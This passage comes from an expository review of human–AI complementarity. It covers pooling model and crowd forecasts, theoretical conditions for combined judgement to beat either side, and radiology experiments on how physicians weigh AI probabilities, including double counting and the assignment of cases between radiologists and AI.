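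For each forecast, the researchers fitted the weights only to questions that had been settled by then. They fitted one set to all sources together and another to each source separately, then blended the two. The blend was equal for a source with 50 settled questions and shifted toward the source's own weights as that number grew.

The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast at 0.0757. Pooling the outside forecast with the four models gave a score of 0.0732, 3.35% better than the outside forecast alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

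The models added more to market and crowd forecasts that drew on fewer people or less trading. Tiwari and colleagues ranked questions by the number of participants or the amount traded. The average weight on the models fell from 0.20 in the least active quarter of questions to 0.03 in the most active quarter. In a separate test on later questions, the gain from adding the models fell from 0.0020 to 0.0001. One explanation is that a busy market already reflects most of the information a model could add, but nobody assigned traders to markets at random, so the questions may differ in other ways.

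In another version of the experiment, the researchers showed the models the outside forecast before asking for their own. The models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, while their average distance from the outside forecast fell from 13 percentage points to 7. Their combination value fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The models scored better alone partly because they moved towards a better forecast, which left them with less to add to it.

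These gains are modest and uncertain. On 1,173 later, held-out questions, the gain was about as large, 0.0023, but its confidence interval included zero. The models also made their forecasts after the events. Their training had ended at least 31 days before each question's forecast date, but the researchers could not rule out that some outcomes had leaked into it. Stronger models that can search the web might add more, or might outperform the outside forecast.

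### How alike the errors are

In the formula, a second source helps if its disagreements with the first correct errors. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) connects this to how similar the two sources are. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images.

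Their model assumes that each person or machine has a hidden score for every category on every image. Scores for the right category tend to be higher than scores for the wrong ones, by an amount that can be called the judge's strength, s, measured relative to the noise. A correlation ρ describes how far two judges' scores rise and fall together on the same images. When the noise in both judges is equally large, the strength of a person and a machine combined as well as possible is

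√[(s_person² + s_machine² − 2ρ × s_person × s_machine) / (1 − ρ²)]

The fitted correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. If a person and a machine each have a strength of 2, together they reach 2.39. Two people of the same strength reach only 2.17, because they are more likely to misjudge the same photographs. If the machine's strength falls to 1.5, the person and machine together reach 2.14, slightly less than two people.

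Steyvers and colleagues count complementarity only when the mixed pair beats both two people and two machines. This is harder than beating one person or one machine, and they found that pairs manage it only in a fairly narrow band where person and machine are about equally good. Even beating one person is not guaranteed. By the same formula, adding a machine with a strength of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.4 to a person with a strength of 2 leaves the pair at exactly 2, although the machine does better than chance. A weaker machine, with a strength of 0.5 and no correlation, raises the pair to 2.06.

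A statistical model combined the answers of people and machines. On the most distorted images, the combined answer was right 63.6% of the time when the model had only the label each side chose. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the model also used both sides' confidence and corrected for each side's typical mistakes. People's confidence ratings contributed about as much as the correction did. These results depended on having images with known answers, and the participants never saw the machines' answers.

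### Knowing when to listen to whom

A doctor working with an algorithm usually has to decide on each case whether to use its answer or their own. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model this by dividing cases into types, with an average loss for the person and for the algorithm on each type. They assume that the combined loss on a type depends only on those two losses and always lies between them. In effect, the pair leans towards the person or the algorithm on each type, but never does better on average than both.

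Under these assumptions complementarity is impossible if one side is at least as good on every type of case, or if the pair gives the person the same weight on every type. The second result applies to choosing between answers but not to averaging forecasts, because it assumes that the combined loss lies between the two individual losses. An average of two probabilities can be closer to the truth overall than either one, as it was on the four forecasting questions, where a fixed weight of 0.32 beat both the crowd and the model.

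Donahue and colleagues give examples in which a doctor and a program grade a disease from 0 to 5. Half of the patients are of each type. The numbers are average errors in grades:

| Example | Patients | Doctor | Program | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar errors | Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Similar errors | Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Very different errors | Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
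| Very different errors | Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

In both examples the doctor's average error is 0.75, the program's is 0.50, and the pair leans towards the better side on each type by the same amount. The pair's average error is 0.53 when the errors are similar, which is worse than the program's, and 0.45 when they are very different, which is better.

The general condition compares the harm from giving weight to the less accurate side, the doctor, with the benefit of doing so on the right cases. The harm is the gap in average loss multiplied by the average weight on the doctor, here 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The benefit is the covariance between the weight on the doctor and the doctor's relative advantage, which measures how reliably the weight rises on cases that suit the doctor. It is 0.100 in the first example and 0.175 in the second.

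The winning pair does worse than the doctor alone on type 2 patients, with an average error of 0.46 instead of 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any pair that achieves complementarity does no better than the person alone on at least one type of case. If the types correlate with race or income, a hospital that reports only the overall gain will miss this disparity.

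### Why calibration is not enough

Two forecasters can need a track record together even if each is calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more forecasters into a yes or no answer, and call a rule reliable if its share of correct answers is never lower than that of the least accurate forecaster. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same forecaster, except when another forecaster is completely certain.

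An invented group of 100 patients shows what can go wrong:

| Doctor | Program | Patients | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The doctor and the program are both perfectly calibrated. Each gives 80% to 50 patients, of whom 40 have pneumonia, and 40% to the other 50, of whom 20 do. If each diagnoses pneumonia when the probability is above 50%, each is right about 70 patients. If the hospital averages the two probabilities, or follows whichever is further from 50%, it diagnoses pneumonia in all 20 patients on whom they disagree. None of the 20 has it, so the hospital is right about only 60 patients. A hospital with a record of past disagreements would know that such patients don't have pneumonia, and would be right about 80.

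Averaging the two forecasts here gives a Brier score of 0.192, which is better than the 0.200 for either one alone. The average of two forecasts can never have a worse Brier score than the worse of the two, so the theorem applies to yes-or-no decisions, not to averaged probabilities. A hospital that averages probabilities and then applies a threshold can therefore have better forecasts but make worse decisions.

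The theorem shows that a bad case exists for every such rule, but not how common bad cases are. The exception for certainty is useful in practice because it lets one side decide while the other steps in only for obvious errors. Professor Glotz's broken leg is close to such a case. A confidence of 95% is not enough, since a forecaster who is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong much more often when the other side disagrees.

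### The record a practitioner needs

A hospital can't check these conditions from two accuracy figures in a brochure. It needs a file of past cases that records the doctor's judgement, the program's output and the true outcome for each. The doctor should record a probability before seeing the program's, because the combination value of Tiwari and colleagues' models roughly halved once the models were given the other forecast. The file should include the program's score as well as its yes or no. Ideally, the outcome comes from a source that neither the doctor nor the program influenced. If the file also records the type of patient and the software version, the hospital can look for the types in Donahue's examples and start again after an update.

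Guo and colleagues describe how to calculate the marginal value from such a file. An analyst trains one statistical model to predict the outcome from the doctor's judgements alone, and another to predict it from the doctor's judgements and the program's output together. For each case, the analyst finds the best decision under each prediction and scores it against the true outcome. The program's marginal value is the average score using both sources minus the average score using the doctor's judgements alone. Swapping the roles of the doctor and the program gives the doctor's marginal value. The analyst should score cases that the models did not train on, because otherwise the model that uses both sources will look better than it is.

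They applied this method to chest X-rays, using five image models and radiologists' written reports to predict blood test results. Every model added information to the reports, and vice versa. But the radiologists had not written their reports to predict blood tests, so a model might add less to the judgment of a radiologist who was asked to do so.

The method counts only information that affects the person's judgement. If a doctor knows about an old operation but does not consider it, the doctor's probability will not reflect it and the data will show no marginal value from it. Guo and colleagues therefore also compare judgements with facts about the case. In an experiment on spotting fake videos, people underused flickering in the face as a cue.

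The number of cases also matters, especially the number of disagreements. In the table of 100 patients, the result depended entirely on the 20 disagreements. Tiwari and colleagues left the outside forecast unchanged until they had 150 settled questions.

### Deciding without outcomes

Some users have no record of the AI's past accuracy. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments in an afternoon, but has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the predictions are. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be sure that using the AI will improve their average performance, for any level of AI quality they consider possible.

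If the person's errors and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI's answers have at least some minimum relationship with the truth, then the person can always gain. The trick is to take the part of the AI's answer that the person's own estimate would not have predicted, and move a small, cautious distance towards it. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, this works only when

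largest possible covariance of the errors < lowest possible covariance of the AI's answer with the truth × share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise

Suppose that 30% of the variance in a forecaster's estimates is noise, and that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5. The limit on the covariance between their errors is then 0.15. For a better forecaster, with 10% noise, the limit is only 0.05. Better forecasters therefore have less reason to use an untested AI, unless they know that it errs differently from them. The limit arises because the forecaster doesn't know how good the AI is. A person who knows the true relationships among their own estimates, the AI's estimates and the truth can gain from any AI whose answer is not redundant.

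Byun and Wilder measured how closely people's errors correlated with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench figure is suspect because the human forecasts in that data had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%. A fault in the data may have pushed people's and models' errors in the same direction.

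They also tried prompts meant to make the models err differently from people. On the forecasting questions, only one of five prompts, the one asking for contrarian reasoning, lowered the correlation, to 0.50. The other four raised it slightly. On the social science experiments, all three prompts lowered it at least a little, but only contrarian reasoning made it negative. That prompt raised the error of the model's own predictions of the experiments from 0.0285 to 0.0351, so a developer tuning the model for its own accuracy would have rejected it. But it gave the best result when combined with the human forecasts, with an error of 0.0049 compared with 0.0052 for the human forecasts alone.

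### A second reader for 920 chest X-rays

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of emergency patients in Türkiye, provides the kind of paired record needed to apply the theory. An emergency physician and the program hChestXR separately read the chest X-rays of 920 patients, and CT scans taken within four hours showed which findings were present. Each reader checked for eight findings, such as fluid, a fracture or a collapsed lung. Each therefore made 7,360 judgements, and the finding was present in 1,232 of them.

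| Method | Findings detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 899 (73.0%) | 181 | 93.0% |
| Physician alone | 764 (62.0%) | 462 | 87.4% |
| Count it if either reports it | 1,109 (90.0%) | 615 | 90.0% |
| Count it only if both report it | 554 (45.0%) | 28 | 90.4% |

Counting a finding if either the physician or the AI reports it raises detection from the AI's 73% to 90%. But any second reader raises detection under this rule. Even one who tossed a coin would bring the rate to 86.5%, while also flagging more than half of the healthy cases. The physician adds 210 correct findings to the AI's but also 434 false alarms, so overall accuracy falls by three points. Neither rule for combining the readers achieves complementarity in accuracy.

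The study's counts also show how likely a finding was for each combination of answers:

| AI | Physician | Judgements | Finding present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 582 | 95% |
| Yes | No | 498 | 69% |
| No | Yes | 644 | 33% |
| No | No | 5,636 | 2% |

The AI is right more often than not in every row, so following it every time minimizes errors, and the physician's marginal value for that goal is zero. The physician's judgment still improves the probability estimates. When the AI reports nothing, the finding has a 5% chance of being present. That chance rises to 33% if the physician sees the finding and falls to 2% if not. As forecasts, the four percentages in the table have a Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.063 for forecasts based on the AI's answer alone.

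The value of that knowledge depends on the decision threshold. If a hospital orders a CT scan whenever the chance of a finding is above 20%, the physician's reading changes the decision in 644 judgements. If it orders one only above 50%, the reading changes no decisions. Counting a finding whenever either reader reports one adds about 2.1 false alarms for each extra finding, so the rule is worthwhile if missing a finding does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a false alarm. Campagner and colleagues add that such a rule suits conditions common among the patients, since there are more false alarms when most patients are healthy.

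The number of false alarms the physician added for each extra case found varies by condition. The AI found 59 of 65 collapsed lungs with only 2 false alarms, and the physician found 5 more but added 23 false alarms, or 4.6 per extra case. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, the physician found 38 more cases and added 67 false alarms, or about 1.8 per extra case. But a missed collapsed lung can be far more dangerous than missed atelectasis, so a hospital might reasonably accept more false alarms to find one.

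A more sensitive setting on the AI might have caught the same findings with fewer false alarms, but the researchers could not test this because the program did not report scores of 50 or below. They also applied the combining rules after the fact, so the figures do not show what the physician would have done with the AI's answer on the screen.

The study tested the physician more strictly than real practice would. One physician read every image without the patient's history, examination, blood tests or earlier X-rays. The 33% therefore reflects only a second look at the same image, without the context doctors usually have, such as an old operation that explains a shadow.

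## How people weigh a machine's probability against their own

The argument that keeping a person in the judgement improves accuracy depends on two assumptions: that the person's own knowledge still informs their judgement after they see the machine's output, and that someone then gives each source the right weight. Experiments with radiologists have found that neither assumption holds reliably.

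### Automation bias, automation neglect and double counting

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at an X-ray. A radiologist's reading has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6, which by itself gives odds of 6 to 9, or 40%.

If the two readings rest on separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds by both ratios, which gives 24 to 9, or 73%. Automation neglect means giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own information. For example, a radiologist who counts the AI's evidence at half weight multiplies by the square root of 6 instead of 6 and gets 52%. Automation bias means giving the AI too much weight. A radiologist who gives it one and a half times the proper weight gets 87%.

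Now suppose the AI examined the same shadow as the radiologist and used everything the radiologist saw, plus some finer detail. The radiologist's reading then adds no information, and the right answer is 40%. A radiologist who still multiplies the ratios and gets 73% has counted the shadow twice. This double counting can happen even when the radiologist knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether someone has weighed an AI's probability correctly. They also need to know how the person's evidence and the AI's relate across many patients. A radiologist who adopts the AI's estimate of 40% has ignored a useful reading if their evidence is separate from the AI's, but has judged perfectly if the AI's evidence includes all of theirs.

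### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured these errors in 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The X-rays came from 324 past patients in Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of various chest findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

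In the four conditions, participants saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included information such as the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can matter a great deal, because a patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, and cancer is more likely without one.

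The AI was CheXpert, a classifier that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image. Before starting, participants read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

The researchers ran the experiment in three ways. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients once, 15 in each of four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In the two smaller groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's answers about the same patient with and without the AI.

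Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the experiment used the judgments of five experienced chest specialists from Mount Sinai as the correct answers. The specialists read every X-ray alongside the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with the panel. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch where the lung should look clear) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

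The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of its output with a radiologist's judgement would have reached 0.88, so working together could have improved on the AI alone. Seeing the AI's output reduced the average gap between participants' probabilities and the AI's from 21 percentage points to 17, but it didn't make participants more accurate. Their average error, the gap between the stated probability and the panel's verdict, was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and adding the AI changed it by +0.003, well within the margin of error. Adding clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%, which was statistically significant.

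The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Participants did better with the AI when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been unsure on their own, and worse when they had been confident that the finding was absent. Few patients had an AI probability above 80%, so there is little evidence on confident positive answers.

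The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, and about 48% of them improved with it. *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, a Harvard Medical School article on an earlier analysis of the same data, stresses that the AI interfered with some radiologists' work for reasons researchers do not fully understand. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at 15 findings instead of two and found that average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. The gain was larger among radiologists who were less accurate unaided and among those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. The second pattern is tentative because it lost statistical significance in several of Martin's own checks.

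### When the AI's answer displaces the patient's history

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the AI reduced the average benefit of clinical history. But history is irrelevant for many patients and decisive for a few, so an average over all patients could hide a loss among those few.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines this possibility. Radiologists read chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and clinical history, and the researchers compared their answers with a fully informed benchmark. Without the AI, clinical history helped most in the cases where it could add the most. When radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the pattern reversed, and they ended up farther from the benchmark in those cases.

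Some reduction is rational if the AI makes the image easier to interpret, because less uncertainty then remains for the history to resolve. Suppose the history alone would shift a radiologist's estimate by 10 percentage points, and a more precise image reading justifies cutting this shift to 8. The reduction in the INSEAD experiment was about 2.6 times the rational one, which in this example would leave a shift of about 5 points.

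The radiologists stayed active but engaged less with the history, and their answers stayed closer to the AI's. The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in every skill group except the most skilled, so a hospital could not avoid it just by hiding the AI in difficult cases. The design closely resembles that of Agarwal and colleagues, whose data are public, so the two papers may share participants and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

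The benefit of clinical context also depends on the condition. The data set *CheXthought* (2026) contains written reasoning about chest X-rays, including 84,515 readings for which clinical context was available. Readers who mentioned the context were right 29.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for those who did not. The gap was largest for a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and lung opacity, where the referral often names or strongly implies the diagnosis. Readers chose whether to mention the context, so some of the difference may come from more careful readers mentioning it more often.

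### Estimating the weights

To find out how participants combined the AI's answer with their own, Agarwal and colleagues used an extension of Bayes' rule that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (odds from own reading)^d

This is Bayes' rule when b and d both equal 1 and the likelihood ratio allows for any overlap. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias means that b is larger. A person who double counts uses the likelihood ratio that the AI's output would have if it were the only evidence.

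The researchers fitted the formula to the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. They first trained a statistical model to estimate the correct probability from the AI's output and the radiologist's reading, then compared three accounts of the radiologists' behaviour. The account in which radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading fitted best, with a misfit score of 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for the two that allowed for overlap. The radiologists therefore double counted the information that the two sources shared. They also underweighted the AI, giving its output a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88.

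In the earlier example, a radiologist using these weights would move from 31% to about 44%. If the AI's evidence is separate from the radiologist's, the right answer is 73%, so 44% is much too low. If the AI's evidence includes all of the radiologist's, 44% is nearly right, because the two errors almost cancel.

They don't always cancel. Suppose again that the base rate is 10%, but the radiologist now puts the probability at 50% and the AI puts it at 20%. Suppose the AI has used everything the radiologist saw, so 20% is correct. Taken by itself, the AI's 20% is a reason to raise the probability, because it is above the base rate, but the radiologist should lower the estimate from 50%.

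| How the radiologist updates from 50% | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 20% |
| Allows for the overlap, but gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight | 41% |
| Treats the AI as independent, at full weight | 69% |
| Treats the AI as independent, at a quarter weight | 55% |

A radiologist whose only error is underweighting the AI's prediction (automation neglect) adjusts her probability in the right direction, but not far enough. If this adjustment changes her decision, the full adjustment would have changed it too, so the new decision is correct given the evidence. Automation neglect alone therefore cannot make assistance harmful. A radiologist who double counts evidence can adjust in the wrong direction, and underweighting then only limits the damage. Automation bias can also do harm, because overweighting the AI's prediction can move her probability past the correct one.

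The guarantee for automation neglect strictly requires radiologists to give their own odds full weight. At the estimated weight of 0.88, their answers also move slightly towards 50%, which can lead to a wrong decision.

Agarwal and colleagues checked this explanation by sorting the readings according to what double counting should do to them:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Model with double counting | Model with neglect only |
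|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| Right direction, possible overshoot | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

The three observed changes nearly cancel when weighted by their shares, so an informative AI can leave the average unchanged. Only the model with double counting predicts the right sign in all three rows, though the effects it predicts are too small. Participants did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

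Another study also found underweighting, but it casts doubt on the formula. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) asked 377 Americans to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Each participant gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise. Across 60,252 pairs of before-and-after answers, the formula gave weights of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the participant's own belief, which is automation neglect again. But the formula captured only 42% of the predictable variation in people's revisions.

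A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people who already lean the AI's way do not move, and people who lean the other way move a little over half the distance to 50%. Someone at 10% who hears "over 21" goes to about 32%, while someone at 70% stays at 70%. The Grether formula implies that the most certain people move least, but in the experiment they moved most when the AI contradicted them. These participants were not experts and received verdicts instead of probabilities, so the rule may not carry over to radiologists. For the radiologists, a more flexible version of the formula led to nearly the same treatment decisions. The estimate of 0.26 is best read as a summary of how far people moved, not necessarily of how they reasoned.

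### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists misuse the AI's answer, a hospital may do better by not showing it to them. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI, based on the AI's probability. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. From participants' treatment decisions, they estimated that a typical radiologist regards a false alarm as half as harmful as a missed finding. They did not know the dollar cost of a missed finding, so they tried a wide range of values.

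For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists become involved in up to 51% of cases, and they should handle most of those without the AI. The AI's help had two opposing effects, which explain both this division of cases and why radiologists did not improve on average. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists improved with its help but still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the most accurate division of cases reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

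If radiologists combined their own probabilities with the AI's perfectly, they would decide many more cases jointly with it. Even then, if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist's reading would not change the decision in those cases.

However, the rule can miss important information in a patient's notes, because it assigns patients according to the AI's probability and the AI sees only the image. If the notes contain the equivalent of Professor Glotz's broken leg, but the AI gives the finding 3%, the case may go to the AI and nobody will read them. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which applies the same three-way choice to data from 159 of these radiologists, leaves out all readings with clinical history. A practical system would need to identify such patients first. It would also need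 to account for radiologists learning that they receive the cases the AI found difficult, which could change how they read them.

### What happens as the AI improves

The division of cases above suits one AI and one group of radiologists. Amin and colleagues ask how the best arrangement changes as the AI improves while people keep double counting. As before, overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

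They measure what each side knows by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let P be the precision of the person's clues, A that of the AI's clues, and B that of the background knowledge both start with, such as the base rate. The average squared error is then 1/(B + P) for the person alone and 1/(B + A) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI's answer but ignores the overlap, it is

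1/T + 2 × overlap × A/T², where T = B + P + A

The first term is the error the person would have if the clues really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Suppose that B, P and A are all 1, so the person and the AI each have an error of 0.50 alone. Together they have an error of 0.43 if the overlap is 45%, 0.48 if it is 67%, and 0.52 if it is 85%, so at the highest overlap the person judges worse after consulting an equally accurate AI.

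The next table shows which arrangement has the smallest error as the AI's precision changes. The figures are multiples of the person's precision, and B and P are still 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | up to 1 | never | above 1 |

When less than half of the AI's information overlaps with a person's, even a weak AI helps someone who counts the shared information twice. Improving the AI makes the pair more accurate, but eventually the AI alone does better than the pair.

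In the middle range, from 50% to 75% for this person, a weak AI does harm because it mostly repeats what the person knows. As an AI improves, it first becomes good enough to help and later good enough to work alone. The time between the two can be short, and a hospital that tests the AI too early may conclude that assistance never works.

Above 75%, joint judgement is never the best choice, and whichever of the person and the AI performs better should work alone. The upper boundary varies with the person's expertise but always lies between 50% and 100%.

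In this model, the AI alone always ends up doing better than the person and the AI together, but only because the person never learns. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would always have something to add, however good the AI became. Training or a better interface could therefore extend the period in which working together is better than using the AI alone.

The exact boundaries would not apply to the radiologists in the experiment. Amin and colleagues assume that people give the AI full weight, but those radiologists gave it about a quarter, which would shrink both the harm from double counting and the gain from new information. The model also applies one arrangement to a whole field, while a hospital can choose case by case. Amin and colleagues illustrate the model with invented values and leave measuring overlap in real professions to future work.

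### How far the radiology results can be trusted

One objection is that the panel's verdict is only the opinion of five more radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with other standards, and some results held up better than others. The AI beat 78% of radiologists when judged against the panel, but only 43% or 48% when judged against the average answer of the other participants, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. Participants may share mistakes, which would make them look more accurate on this second test, but the claim that the AI was better than most of them depends on who sets the standard.

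The finding that the AI gave no average gain held up better than the finding that clinical history helped. Across six alternative analyses, the AI's effect on the average error ranged from −0.006, a very small improvement, to +0.019, a clear harm. The benefit of clinical history shrank to an insignificant 0.004 when the researchers kept only clear-cut cases, and it disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. The panel that marked the answers had read the history, so it shared that information with the participants who also had it.

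The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. When the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' own probabilities before estimating the weights, the weight on the AI rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading fell to 0.64, which leaves almost no automation neglect. Some of the apparent neglect may therefore come from how radiologists use a probability scale. The model with double counting still fitted far better than its rivals after this recalibration.

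The participants do not seem to have been careless, even though they read old cases remotely and knew that no patient depended on them. Their judgements disagreed with the panel's about 19% of the time, as did those of the Stanford radiologists who originally read the X-rays for patient care. The chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

Unlike the experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) shows how people's use of an AI changes over years of practice. It covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a large American health system that introduced an AI to flag blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and only 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have come to trust it too much, which is known as automation bias. The rejection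 rates can't show which happened, because the researchers had no independent verdict on most scans.

Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same, but they are a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. Experiments have also found people trusting advice too much. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians at all levels of expertise were susceptible to wrong advice about chest X-rays. The advice was labeled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist, so the problem may not be specific to machines. Automation neglect is therefore a finding about one group at one stage of experience, and a hospital's own staff may not err in the same direction.

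CheXpert dates from 2019, and later AI is much stronger. A more accurate classifier would change the division of cases, probably in the AI's favour. It would not by itself prevent double counting, because it would still use the same image as the radiologist. The overlap may even extend to the patient's history. Wang and colleagues point out that X-ray models can score well on collapsed lungs partly because some patients already have a chest drain visible in the image. A radiologist who learns about the treatment from the notes and also trusts the model's high probability may be counting one fact twice.

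The advice to keep radiologists and AI apart is more likely to become outdated as AI improves, because it assumes that the AI saves no time. In the experiment, it slowed participants by about 4%. Newer systems draft explanations and reports. In a test described in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists took about 2.5 minutes to read and report an abnormal X-ray with the AI's help, compared with about 5.5 minutes without it. At the $3.60 per minute that Agarwal and colleagues use for a radiologist's time, that would save about $11 per abnormal case. If the faster readings were about as accurate, that saving could make joint reading the best choice for many cases now better left to a radiologist alone.

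## What human forecasters add when AI forecasts as well as they do

The radiologists in the last section worked with an AI that was more accurate than most of them. In forecasting elections, prices and wars, by contrast, the best AI systems and the best people now do about equally well. Researchers can also check these forecasts against what happened, so they don't need a panel of experts to decide who was right.

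### How relative skill changes what a person can add

The formula for disagreement and error showed that a less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one. Rewriting it in terms of accuracy shows how far this goes. Let M be the machine's Brier score, P the person's, and r the correlation between their errors (the average product of the two errors, divided by √(M × P)). If the person is the less accurate of the two, their forecast deserves a positive weight when

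r < √(M / P)

Suppose the person's Brier score stays at 0.100 and r stays at 0.8 while developers keep improving the machine:

| Machine's score | Best weight on the person | Score of the pool | Gain over the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 50% | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 0.090 | 37% | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| 0.080 | 23% | 0.078 | 0.002 |
| 0.070 | 8% | 0.070 | 0.0003 |
| 0.064 | 0% | 0.064 | 0 |

Combining human and AI forecasts helps most when the two are equally accurate, and the gain shrinks quickly as one becomes more accurate than the other. Even when they are equal, the gain depends on how much their errors differ. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, combining two forecasters who each score 0.100 would improve the score by only 0.0025. High correlations are common for yes-or-no events because a surprising outcome gives all the forecasters large errors.

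### Forecasting tournaments and the first hybrids

Entrants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities for possible future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In 2010 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. Teams competed to find the best ways of collecting, combining and presenting probability judgements about world events, as *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes.

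One team, the Good Judgment Project, found that some of its volunteers forecast much better than the rest, and called them superforecasters. They tend to start from the base rate of similar past events, adjust it for what is unusual about the present case, and revise often. According to an *Economist* article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

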